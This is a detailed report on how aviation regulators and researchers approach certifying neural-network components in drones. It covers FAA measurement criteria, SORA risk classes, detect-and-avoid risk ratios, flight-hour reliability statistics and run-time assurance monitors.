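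### Six things to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the agency expects applicants to set requirements for each one and then show that the deployed system meets them. For a drone's aircraft-detecting camera, the evidence might look like this:

| Characteristic | What it means | Possible evidence for the camera |
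|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the correct answer in the data | Fly a second aircraft past with a satellite receiver on board, and compare the camera's reported directions with the true ones |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Test it on aircraft in the daylight it was designed for, then on night scenes, a wet lens and an empty sky |
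| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | Count the new encounters in which it reports the aircraft too late or never |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Check that about 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 really contain an aircraft |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Darken or blur the images and record how much closer an aircraft has to be before the camera reports it |
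| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all the valid inputs | Count the images for each combination of aircraft type, distance, background and light |

"Precision" here is not the ratio that developers usually pair with recall. It means closeness to the right answer.

Expected error is the easiest to turn into a test plan, as long as the testers count encounters and not frames. If the camera's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the testers need 0.99ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes 299 encounters without a miss. If the camera misses once, they need 473. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss, and if the authority wants the 1% limit shown separately for each of twenty combinations of light and background, the total is about 6,000. This is expensive but feasible.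 Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel in Evans that the drone company Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters to train its detection algorithms.

Behaviour outside the intended conditions is harder to measure, because no list can cover everything that might appear in front of a camera. Luettig and colleagues built a learned lamp identifier that recognised every new lamp of the four colours in its training and validation data. But when they connected electric motors or left the socket empty, it still named a colour every time, usually with 100% confidence. A developer therefore can't offer a perception model's confidence scores as evidence without checking them against the ground truth, including on images from outside the intended conditions.

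Unlike the others, data completeness is a property of the images rather than the model. The FAA needs it because a miss rate describes only the conditions in the test. The FAA therefore has to ask one of EASA's main questions, and it faces the same difficulty the MLEAP researchers had in establishing that a collection is complete.

### The Collins Aerospace agreement

The FAA uses issue papers to settle questions that existing guidance does not resolve. Each paper records the question and the method of compliance that the agency and the applicant agree on. The best-documented issue paper for a neural network concerns the cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace. The adviser is not a perception system, since it takes in numbers and returns a number.

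Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel in Evans that "the goal was to test the certification path itself," not to develop a new capability. A level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore was a low-risk way to test that path.

Collins began with a white paper on the network's design, training and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the part on training covered where the data came from, how the company selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings it used. After more than a year of work, the two sides recorded their agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

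Although the FAA emphasised the finished model, it also received an account of how Collins had made it, and a European reviewer would find most of the file familiar.

The Collins case is a weak precedent for cameras. The FAA separates networks that solve equations efficiently from those that recognise features in an image or perceive their surroundings. Developers can check the first kind against a conventional program as often as they like, but for a camera that detects aircraft, each correct answer requires a flight or a person to label a picture. Collins usefully established that the FAA will agree on a method for a frozen network under existing rules, but the case did not address the difficulty of getting correct answers for perception.

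### Intent, correctness and innocuity

For components that DO-178C does not fit, the FAA, NASA and industry have been developing another kind of argument, called the Overarching Properties. The applicant has to show three things, whatever the technology:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the finished system does what its developers specified, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
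- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the specification did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly, and reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step. In ordinary software, innocuity means finding the code that does not trace to any requirement, but a neural network has no such separable part. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

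Luettig and colleagues tried the method on the level A version of their lamp identifier, intended for emergency lighting. Even with 1,600 electrical measurements, from twenty lamps of each colour, they could not complete the argument. They had no accepted way to show that their list of operating conditions was complete, or that they had thought of every device someone might plug in by mistake. No metric could show that they had tested enough, and they could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

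Because the identifier was so confident about motors, the researchers had added a second network to reject unfamiliar measurements. It caught the motors and empty sockets, but in the temperature tests it failed to reject a different type of green lamp that was electrically similar to a blue one. This component reads only a short list of voltages from a lamp, so unfamiliar inputs are probably harder to catch with a camera, which records millions of pixels and may have the entire sky in view.

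General Electric researchers have since applied the properties to vision in an FAA-funded project. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras to keep itself on the runway centreline after touchdown. Each camera feeds a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The researchers assign the system level A because a wrong estimate could be catastrophic.

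Their example network was trained on about 179,000 simulator images of one runway, each shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. On the test images, its combined squared error for position and angle was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies, but 15.7 at night. The average error over all the test images was about 6.4, which is not close to the error in any of the four conditions. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error of 69 at night. The data are artificial and the network is tiny, so the figures don't show how well real landing systems perform, but they are a good argument for requiring separate results for each condition.

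For innocuity, Paul and colleagues count any output that could contribute to an accident as a failure, even an occasional error of the kind everyone expects from a neural network. They no longer try to find the unwanted part of the network. The developers must then address the failure through requirements on either the network or the equipment that receives its outputs. In the example, the flight computer must announce a fault if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This is sensible, but it catches only disagreement, and darkness might cause all three networks to make the same error.

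The researchers list as open questions how to assign a network a failure probability, as engineers do for ordinary sensors; how to test whether a dataset is representative; and how to detect a network's failures in operation. An applicant would need answers to the first two to give the FAA solid figures for expected error and data completeness.

### What has followed the roadmap

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a broader study that the FAA published in June 2026, covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It reviews methods for verifying learned components and for containing their errors in flight. It finds that it is still unclear how to certify such components with confidence, and that developers need better methods for handling uncertainty in a model's output. It recommends new standards and certification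 processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. These recommendations seem to be in tension with the principle of using what already exists, though the two are compatible if the law stays the same and only the methods change. Even so, the study indicates that more methods are missing than the roadmap's calm tone suggests.

Neither this study nor the General Electric report is FAA policy. The FAA had planned to produce a draft policy statement and a draft memo on machine learning by the end of 2024, then position papers drawing general lessons from several projects in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars or for an industry standard on testing models only by their inputs and outputs. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, a page dated 28 September 2026, lists no drafts on any subject.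 According to the roadmap, authorities might be able to agree on methods for highly critical functions in three to five years, which means 2027 at the earliest.

### Agreements that the next applicant cannot read

Most issue papers stay between the FAA and the company concerned, partly because they contain trade secrets. A start-up with an aircraft-detecting camera can learn that Collins reached an agreement, but not necessarily which accuracy figures or sample sizes satisfied the agency, so it may have to negotiate the same points again. Collins has long experience with the FAA and still needed over a year for a level D function. Researchers outside the agency also can't check whether the FAA asked for enough evidence.

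The FAA argues that rules written before anyone has certified a network may set the wrong requirements, and that publication should come later, once several projects have produced a stable pattern. In the meantime, a company can get a decision without waiting for a standard. This argument has some merit, since the European companies that waited for ED-324 are still waiting. But it depends on the FAA eventually publishing, and the agency itself accepts that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI. A House bill in the 119th U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan to improve the issue paper process and create stable policy.

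A deeper objection is that measured properties are only as reliable as the test data. Suppose the camera passes all 299 encounters, but the test pilots flew only on clear mornings, when the aircraft was available. The calculation would be correct, but its conclusion would not apply to hazy afternoons. Durand made a similar point about training data. He told the panel that developers must prove their data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet, which he thought hard but manageable.

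The training-process view has the same weakness, but measurement at least lets an authority that suspects haze is a problem fly the camera with its model frozen on a hazy day and count the misses. For conditions that nobody has thought of, records of where the training images came from may be the only clue that something is missing, so the FAA has reason to keep asking for them, as it did with Collins.

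### Certifying the same camera twice

A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets currently faces two sets of expectations. EASA expects evidence for its objectives on data, training and the conversion of the network for the aircraft's computer, while the FAA expects requirements and results for its six characteristics. The manufacturer can use the same images and test flights for both, but it has to write two plans, negotiate two agreements and answer two teams of specialists.

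Changes to the network are likely to be the costly part. If EASA's reviewers find a gap in the training data and the developers retrain the network, the FAA's measurements apply only to the old version. The developers then have to repeat at least some of the FAA tests, and if those reveal a problem, the network may have to change again.

Bezzecchi and colleagues give no figure for the cost, but they expect it to rise so steeply that it would "likely preclude the use of ML technologies". All three work for manufacturers that would have to pay it, so they have an interest in exaggerating it. But the mechanism they describe is real, and it affects cheap products most, because the cost of two rounds of approval might be ruinous for a delivery drone even if it is tolerable for a helicopter.

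They would like the two authorities to run joint projects and to accept each other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union. Pham says the FAA's goal is mutual acceptance of design approvals, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also asks regulators for mutual recognition. For conventional software, both authorities accept the same standard, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to be the shared standard for learned components, but the FAA thinks it focuses too much on process, while EASA worries that it will arrive too late for its rulemaking. Until the authorities agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to build learned components in modules that can satisfy whichever authority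 is stricter on each point.

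## The view that the operation should be limited and reliability shown in flight

Many drone regulators and operators would rather start by assessing the risk of the flight than by examining the neural network. A small drone that crashes in an empty field hurts nobody, whether the cause was a neural network or a loose wire. An authority can therefore restrict where the drone flies, let it build up flight hours there, and allow it over more people as its record grows. On this view, nobody has to explain the network's weights or prove that the training images were complete.

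The reasoning rests on a multiplication:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control

Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.0005 people on average. If the operator loses control once in 1,000 flight hours, the drone would kill an average of one person every two million hours. Over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill one every 20,000 hours. The operator could therefore reduce expected deaths a hundredfold by flying over the farmland instead, without changing the software.

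European authorities apply this reasoning through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adapts version 2.5 for the EU's specific category. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, it is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* sets out Britain's version and explains that JARUS chose the targets so that drones would pose no more risk to people outside the operation than crewed aircraft do.

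### A delivery flight through SORA

For example, a drone 1.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres a second, might carry parcels from a depot over meadows to houses at the edge of a town. The pilot would not be able to see it for most of the way.

The operator first assesses the risk to people on the ground. For a drone of this size and speed, SORA gives a ground risk class of 3 over meadows with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, and 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000. The operator has to use the highest density on the route, so the whole flight starts at 6. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold change in risk. The operator can lower the class to 5 because most people in the suburb are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof, and to 4 with a parachute that softens the impact.

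SORA then assigns one of four air risk classes, from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft. The class depends partly on height and on whether the airspace is controlled, near an airport or above a town. Suppose this route is in class b, where an encounter is unlikely but not negligible.

Ground class 4 and air class b together give integrity level III on a scale from I to VI. The level expresses how confident the authority must be that the operation will stay under control. In air class c the same flight would be at level IV, and without the two deductions for ground risk it would be at level V. The operator has to address 17 safety objectives, covering everything from crew training to bad weather. The one on system safety shows how quickly the demands on the designer grow:

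| Integrity level | Tolerable losses of control | Evidence that the design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| I | about 1 in 10 hours | None required |
| II | about 1 in 100 hours | None required, unless the design has novel or complex features |
| III | about 1 in 1,000 hours | The designer's own declaration, with a hazard assessment |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | Design verification by EASA |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | An EASA type certificate |
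| VI | 1 in a million hours | An EASA type certificate |

At level III, the designer works out what happens when each function fails and declares that the design minimises the hazards from probable failures. A short written justification with diagrams is enough. This objective requires an industry standard only from level V, for software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Our delivery drone could therefore meet it without DO-178C or any of the learning assurance that EASA has developed. A neural network would probably count as a novel feature at level II, but a statement with diagrams is enough there too.

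This is proportionate as long as the drone's surroundings limit the harm. But the population figures are based on crashes at random spots. When a landing-site detector misses a toddler, the drone is under control and descending into a garden where someone may have come out to collect a parcel. The deduction for people being indoors is least convincing at that moment. SORA's design objectives also mostly cover malfunctions and failures, and a network that misses a toddler has not malfunctioned, because it is working as trained.

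### Where a learned component earns credit

A drone flying out of sight needs no detect-and-avoid system in air class a, but needs one of low, medium or high performance in classes b, c and d respectively. For class b, EASA accepts equipment built to lower standards than other aviation equipment, and expects a drone below 500 feet to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly. In class d, authorities are expected to insist on recognised industry standards if such flights become routine. A good detector meets the detect-and-avoid requirement but doesn't lower the integrity level, which is separate. Without one, the operator would have to meet the requirement with observers on the ground or by staying away from other traffic.

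A network that spots people below could also reduce ground risk. Observing the ground during the flight is worth one point, which should correspond to about 90% fewer people at risk. If the network finds 95% of the people below and the drone avoids nine in ten of those, the reduction is about 86%, which is not enough. The operator would need measurements of the network to claim the point, so the FAA's questions about expected error apply again whenever the network is meant to reduce risk.

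Visual navigation matters because a drone that miscalculates its position may leave the approved area. Our operator has to consider the population within 5.4 kilometres, the distance the drone covers in three minutes at top speed. EASA requires stronger containment if there are large crowds nearby or the area is too densely populated. Software whose errors could take the drone beyond its safety buffer then has to follow an accepted industry standard. A designer can avoid this requirement for the network by fitting an independent device that ends the flight at the boundary.

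Researchers at the German Aerospace Center see SORA as an opportunity for machine learning. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues compare SORA's operating limits to the operational design domain of a network. If the authority permits flights only in daylight, developers can train a specialised network that doesn't have to work at night. A learned component's failure rate would be the most useful number in a risk assessment, but they concede that nobody has settled how to assign one.

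### Testing the whole drone

The FAA has used flight records for type certification too. Its airworthiness standards for aeroplanes and helicopters fit small delivery drones badly, so it treats some of these drones as a "special class" and writes criteria for each design. According to the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, these criteria should provide the same level of safety as its existing standards for other aircraft.

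The central requirement is durability and reliability testing. The manufacturer describes the intended operation and must then fly the drone under those conditions without a failure that causes, for example, a crash or a loss of control. The FAA originally planned to base the tests on the population density below the drone, but in its final criteria for the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, it based them on the drone's operating limits instead (FAA, 2022). The FAA also wants ordinary pilots to fly the tests. It explained, in response to a comment on another drone's criteria, that the tests should not depend on experts with thousands of hours of flying experience. The Matternet M2 was the first drone to earn an FAA type certificate. O'Connor's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that it carries up to 2 kilograms over distances of up to 20 kilometres.

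Flight testing of this kind catches faults that a software review might miss, such as a camera that shakes loose or a processor that overheats and drops frames. It is much worse at showing how the drone handles rare events in the outside world. If no paraglider appears during the test programme, for example, the manufacturer does not learn whether the drone would have detected one.

### What Part 108 would change

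Type certification takes too long for companies that revise their drones every year, and each operator has to negotiate its own waivers. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, a manufacturer would instead declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) advised manufacturers to start adapting their design, production and paperwork to the proposed rule. Operators' duties would include training programmes, detailed records and cybersecurity policies.

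The proposal would require drones flying beyond visual line of sight to detect and avoid other aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, operators would also have to know the position and height of every drone throughout the flight. The FAA calls the rule performance-based, meaning that it sets the required results and leaves the technical detail to standards. The standards the FAA accepts will therefore largely determine whether manufacturers have to show anything about their training data or their networks' errors. This approach is reasonable for fast-changing products, but the main aviation standard for machine-learning components is still a draft.

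The FAA missed its 7 December deadline for the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported the next morning that the White House was still reviewing it. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, urged the government to publish both the rule and a companion rule for companies that provide traffic services to drones.

The main dispute is over the plan to give drones right of way over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Under the current Part 107, drones must yield to all other aircraft. DroneXL (2026) reports that, by the FAA's count, more than half of about 3,100 substantive comments dealt with this question. The agency reopened the comment period to hear more about it.

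AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the existing principle that the less manoeuvrable aircraft has priority. It also wants every drone flying out of its operator's sight to be able to avoid other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. Gliders and many ultralights have no electrical system to run a standard transmitter. The FAA's answer is a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their priority over drones. Government tests of portable devices in 2024 found that the signal weakens depending on where the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built, and that these losses can compound.

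AOPA has the stronger safety argument. A glider pilot required by a right-of-way rule to avoid a drone 1.5 metres across may not be able to see it. The FAA itself told GAO that an earlier advisory committee, which had proposed something similar, had overlooked how hard it would be for some low-flying aircraft to give way. The drone companies' best reply is that sensors for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position add weight, and a heavier drone does more damage if it hits something.

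GAO reports that by December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA had accepted cameras, microphones and ground radar for at least one operator each, but most of the waivers relied on receiving ADS-B radio broadcasts. People in the industry told GAO that cameras struggle to tell aircraft from birds and that microphones pick up wind and traffic noise. So although years of safe flight under these waivers are good evidence about radio receivers, they are weak evidence about how well neural networks detect paragliders.

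GAO also found that the FAA had not set clear roles and milestones for including drones in its goal of having all aircraft share their positions electronically by about 2035. GAO recommended that the FAA do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

### The risk ratio

Standards for detect and avoid measure success with a single number, the risk ratio. Engineers simulate a large set of encounters twice, once with the system and once without it, and count the near collisions:

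risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it

A system that has no effect scores 1, and one that causes more near collisions than it prevents scores above 1. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition of a near collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The definition suits crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller distances for small drones.

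For small drones meeting crewed aircraft, the main standard is F3442, from the standards body ASTM. Its 2020 edition set these limits, shown beside the international ones for the collision-avoidance systems that airliners carry:

| System | Against aircraft that broadcast or carry a compatible system | Against aircraft that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone (ASTM F3442, 2020 edition) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
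| Airliner system (ICAO) | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The 0.30 comes from *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), and the other three figures come from *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories as Aircraft Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2022). These figures may have changed, because ASTM has revised the standard since then, most recently in May 2025. The free summary of the current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), describes its scope but not the thresholds. RTCA, the American body behind DO-178C, has separate standards in DO-365, for larger remotely piloted aircraft, and DO-396, for a collision-avoidance system designed for small drones.

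A ratio of 0.30 means that three out of ten near collisions still happen. The standard is only for airspace where encounters are rare, and it excludes SORA's class d. Meeting SORA's target of one collision per 10 million hours depends heavily on that restriction. If one near collision in ten is an actual collision, a drone with a ratio of 0.30 meets the target only where it would have a near collision less than about once in 300,000 hours without the system.

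*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance* defends the limit of 0.30 by comparing it with the risk ratio for two human pilots looking out for each other. It estimates the pilots' ratio at between 0.004 and 0.24, which is better than the limit. But because a drone is small, a near collision with one is less likely to end in contact, and after allowing for this the paper concludes that encounters with drones would be at least as safe as today's encounters between crewed aircraft. Its figures are less reassuring than that conclusion, because the drone's adjusted result falls inside the range for human pilots, who do better in the best conditions.

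The risk ratio suits this view because it measures the performance of the whole system, whatever technology it uses. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's delivery business, states that a small drone can reliably detect aircraft without ADS-B only within a kilometre. At a closing speed of 85 metres a second, that leaves less than 12 seconds, and the drone needs several of those to move a few tens of metres aside.

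They compared two ways of choosing the direction. The simpler one steers directly away from the point where the other aircraft is predicted to pass. The second allows for the fact that a camera measures direction well but distance badly, so errors in the other aircraft's predicted position mostly lie in the plane formed by the two flight paths. Moving within that plane could take the drone towards the other aircraft, so the second method steers at a right angle to the plane. In simulated encounters, it did substantially better than the simpler method with the same detector.

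A manufacturer can thus improve its risk ratio without improving its network. But the simulation has to include a model of how often the network misses aircraft and how badly it misjudges distance. If that model understates these errors, the simulated risk ratio will look better than it should. Under an ASTM guide updated in January 2026, developers should therefore check their models against flight tests before relying on simulated results. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024), which covers flights with three sensors, concludes that every combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment.

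### How many hours are enough

If a drone loses control at a constant average rate of r times per hour, the chance that it flies n hours without losing control is e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n hours without a loss of control, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour.

EASA uses this rule directly. It asks designers who rely on flight tests for at least 30 failure-free hours at integrity level I, 300 at level II and 3,000 at level III. The tests must cover the full range of intended conditions, including the extremes, with the same procedures and maintenance as in service. EASA considers the method infeasible from level IV. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, and showing one below one in a million takes 3 million.

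That may be too pessimistic for level IV. A hundred drones that each fly eight hours a day accumulate 30,000 hours in 38 days. If one of them loses control once in that time, the fleet needs about 47,000 hours in total, or two months. At level VI the same fleet would need ten years without a failure, and it would need a century to demonstrate the target for mid-air collisions directly.

Flight hours are also a bad measure of a function that the drone seldom uses. The ASTM standard covers airspace where a drone meets a crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. If that means four days of flying, a drone would have about 31 encounters in 3,000 hours. Even if it handled all of them, its true failure rate per encounter could still be 9%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 encounters without a failure, or nearly 29,000 hours of flying. Most of those encounters might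 also be with aircraft that broadcast their position.

Worse, the operator may not notice the failures. An engine failure is obvious, but a drone that fails to detect a paraglider 80 metres away continues along its route and logs a successful delivery. Unless the paraglider complains or someone reviews the footage, the operator will count that hour as free of failures.

EASA also lets operators use their flight record to expand into more densely populated areas. In its example, an operator flies at level II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre, completes 3,000 hours without losing control, and may then fly over areas with up to 5,000, provided everything else stays the same and the denser area brings no new hazards. This is sound for a motor, which runs the same way whatever is below. But a camera used to detect people on a landing pad will encounter prams, trampolines and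 crowded pavements that were absent from the sparser areas. For learned perception, a denser population is a new operating condition, and the authority should not count all the earlier hours towards it.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates needed in systems such as airliner flight controls, because the tests would take far too long. Running several independently written versions does not solve the problem, since showing that they fail independently would take just as much testing. Their conclusion doesn't rule out 30,000 hours for a delivery drone, but it does apply to a target of one collision in 10 million hours.

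The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for n hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another n hours without failure. Anyone who claims much more must be relying on something besides the test.

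Earlier evidence can legitimately supply the difference, but only up to a point. Suppose design reviews and laboratory tests leave an engineer 90% sure that a drone loses control once in a million hours, with a 10% chance that the rate is really one in 1,000. A drone with the worse rate would get through 3,000 hours without losing control only 5% of the time, so after a clean trial the engineer can be more than 99% sure that the drone has the better rate. But if the alternative is a rate of one in 100,000, the worse drone would pass the same trial 97% of the time. Passing then does little to distinguish the two rates, and the engineer is still only about 90% sure.

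Confidence in a learned component can come from records of how the developers trained it and measurements of how it behaves. An operator who wants to fly over farmland can largely do without this evidence, but one who wants to fly over a city needs the kind that EASA and the FAA have been trying to define.

### Why updates threaten the count

This approach assumes that the drone stays the same. EASA allows differences from the tested configuration only if they do not undermine the result, and lets operators pool their flight hours only if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. An engineer can usually judge what a new propeller changes, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights which situations the network now handles differently. For example, a network retrained to recognise more helicopters may have become worse at recognising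 paragliders.

If the authority treats each retrained network as a new design, the count of flight hours restarts at zero. With an update every four weeks, the fleet of a hundred drones would fly about 22,400 hours on each version. That supports a rate of about one in 7,500 hours, so the company would never reach the one in 10,000 for level IV, however many years it flew safely. If the authority counts the earlier hours, it credits the new network with the performance of a network that is no longer in use.

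Operators can ease this dilemma by saving their footage and running each new version of the network on it before release. This would show whether the new network still finds the aircraft that the old one found, and it costs far less than repeating the flight hours. It is a much weaker test for aircraft that the old network missed, because people may not have known to label them.

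## The view that a trusted monitor should guard the learned component

Run-time assurance aims to make the drone's safety independent of the network, so that retraining matters less. The designers accept that they can't certify the network, and build two simpler things that they can certify: a monitor that watches the flight, and a safe alternative, such as landing, that takes over when the monitor finds a problem. Programmers can write both under DO-178C because it is possible to specify fully what each should do. The network then only has to be right often enough for most parcels to arrive.

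The main attraction of a trusted monitor is that nobody has to predict the network's mistakes. A monitor that ends any flight about to leave its approved area works equally well whether the drone strayed because of a gap in the training images, a broken sensor or a typing error in the route. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating most of the approval, a benefit that ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) lists.

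That standard, F3269, is the main one for run-time assurance. It grew out of NASA's work on small drones between 2015 and 2017, and its first edition came out in 2017. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, traces the idea to the simplex architecture, a 1998 design for control systems that one of its inventors later summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

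### How the parts fit together

F3269 uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody can assure, which here is the network and any software that depends on it to steer. An input manager checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them, for instance by testing whether the drone could have reached its new satellite-navigation position in the time since the last one. The safety monitor compares the drone's behaviour with fixed limits. If the drone is about to break one, the monitor triggers a switch that replaces the network's commands with those of a recovery function.

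The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. A drone flying at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a needs this much room to stop:

distance = vt + v²/2a

A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second travels 10 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it then needs another 50 metres to stop. A monitor that guards a boundary must therefore trigger at least 60 metres inside it, and earlier to allow for wind and position errors.

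Designers also have to show that, for every condition in which they want to use the network, they have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that keeps the drone safe. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if either is missing, designers must develop it or forbid the drone to operate under that condition.

The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the network's job would otherwise require. But Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that when these trusted parts are at level A, current practice still requires at least level C for the function they guard. The first release of ED-324 will go no higher than level C, so the two standards might work well together, but the manufacturer would still need evidence about the network.

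The clearest examples of this approach do not monitor perception. In a German study of cargo drones, the monitor compares the drone's position with a stored boundary and terminates the flight if the drone crosses it. Auto GCAS, which pulls a military aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, relies on a stored terrain map. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the requirements for Auto GCAS, including one that forbids it to act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That rule makes sense with a pilot on board, but on a drone that nobody is watching, a broken monitor should itself be a reason to end the flight.

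### What a drone can do instead

Early demonstrations with learned components used taxiing, in which a neural network keeps an aircraft on the centreline using camera images. Taxiing is a relatively safe first test because an aircraft on the ground can usually just stop. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposed surrounding the learned component with monitors so that unexpected behaviour in it could not affect safety. A Boeing team also ran monitors in a flight simulator for a US military research programme, according to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

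A drone in the air has no equally safe choice. Hovering helps if the drone is about to hit a crane, but it drains the battery and may leave the drone in a paraglider's path, and most fixed-wing drones can't hover. Climbing takes the drone away from wires and people but towards other aircraft. Returning along the outbound route works only while the drone knows where it is, so it doesn't help when visual navigation fails.

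The drone needs clear ground to land on, but the monitor may have just disconnected the component that finds it. The operator can store the positions of emergency sites before take-off, but there may be people on a site when the drone needs it. A parachute needs no perception, but it does need enough height to open, and the drone then drifts with the wind onto whatever is below. In general, the recovery methods that depend least on perception also give the least control over where the drone comes down.

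Monitors may call for conflicting recoveries at the same time, such as a climb to avoid a wire and a descent to avoid a helicopter. F3269 therefore requires designers to set priorities in advance, so that the switch receives only one instruction.

### What perception monitors can detect

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Light, height, position or visibility against the operational design domain | A daylight network in use at dusk | Errors inside the limits, or caused by conditions nobody listed |
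| Second sensor | Whether radar or lidar agrees with the camera | An aircraft that only the camera missed | An aircraft that both missed |
| Consistency | Whether detections make sense over time and in space | An aircraft that vanishes in mid-air | An aircraft that never appeared |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Whether the image resembles the training images | Snow, if there was none in training | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
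| Internal-behaviour monitor | Whether values inside the network look as they did for correct answers | Some errors on familiar images | Errors that leave those values looking normal |
| Conformal prediction | How large the errors were on a separate set of images | Position errors, by adding a margin | Objects with no box to enlarge |

Limits on operating conditions are the easiest to certify because they are plain rules, but the monitor needs a sensor to check each one. For example, a monitor with only a clock and a satellite receiver can't enforce a rule against operating in fog. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes tools that turn a written operational design domain into a monitor and test it in simulated rain, snow and fog.

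An out-of-distribution detector flags images that differ from the training data, but a safety engineer cares about the images the network gets wrong. These are not quite the same, because networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Fenn and colleagues add that many of these detectors are also trained on data, and a manufacturer that can't certify one neural network gains little by guarding it with another.

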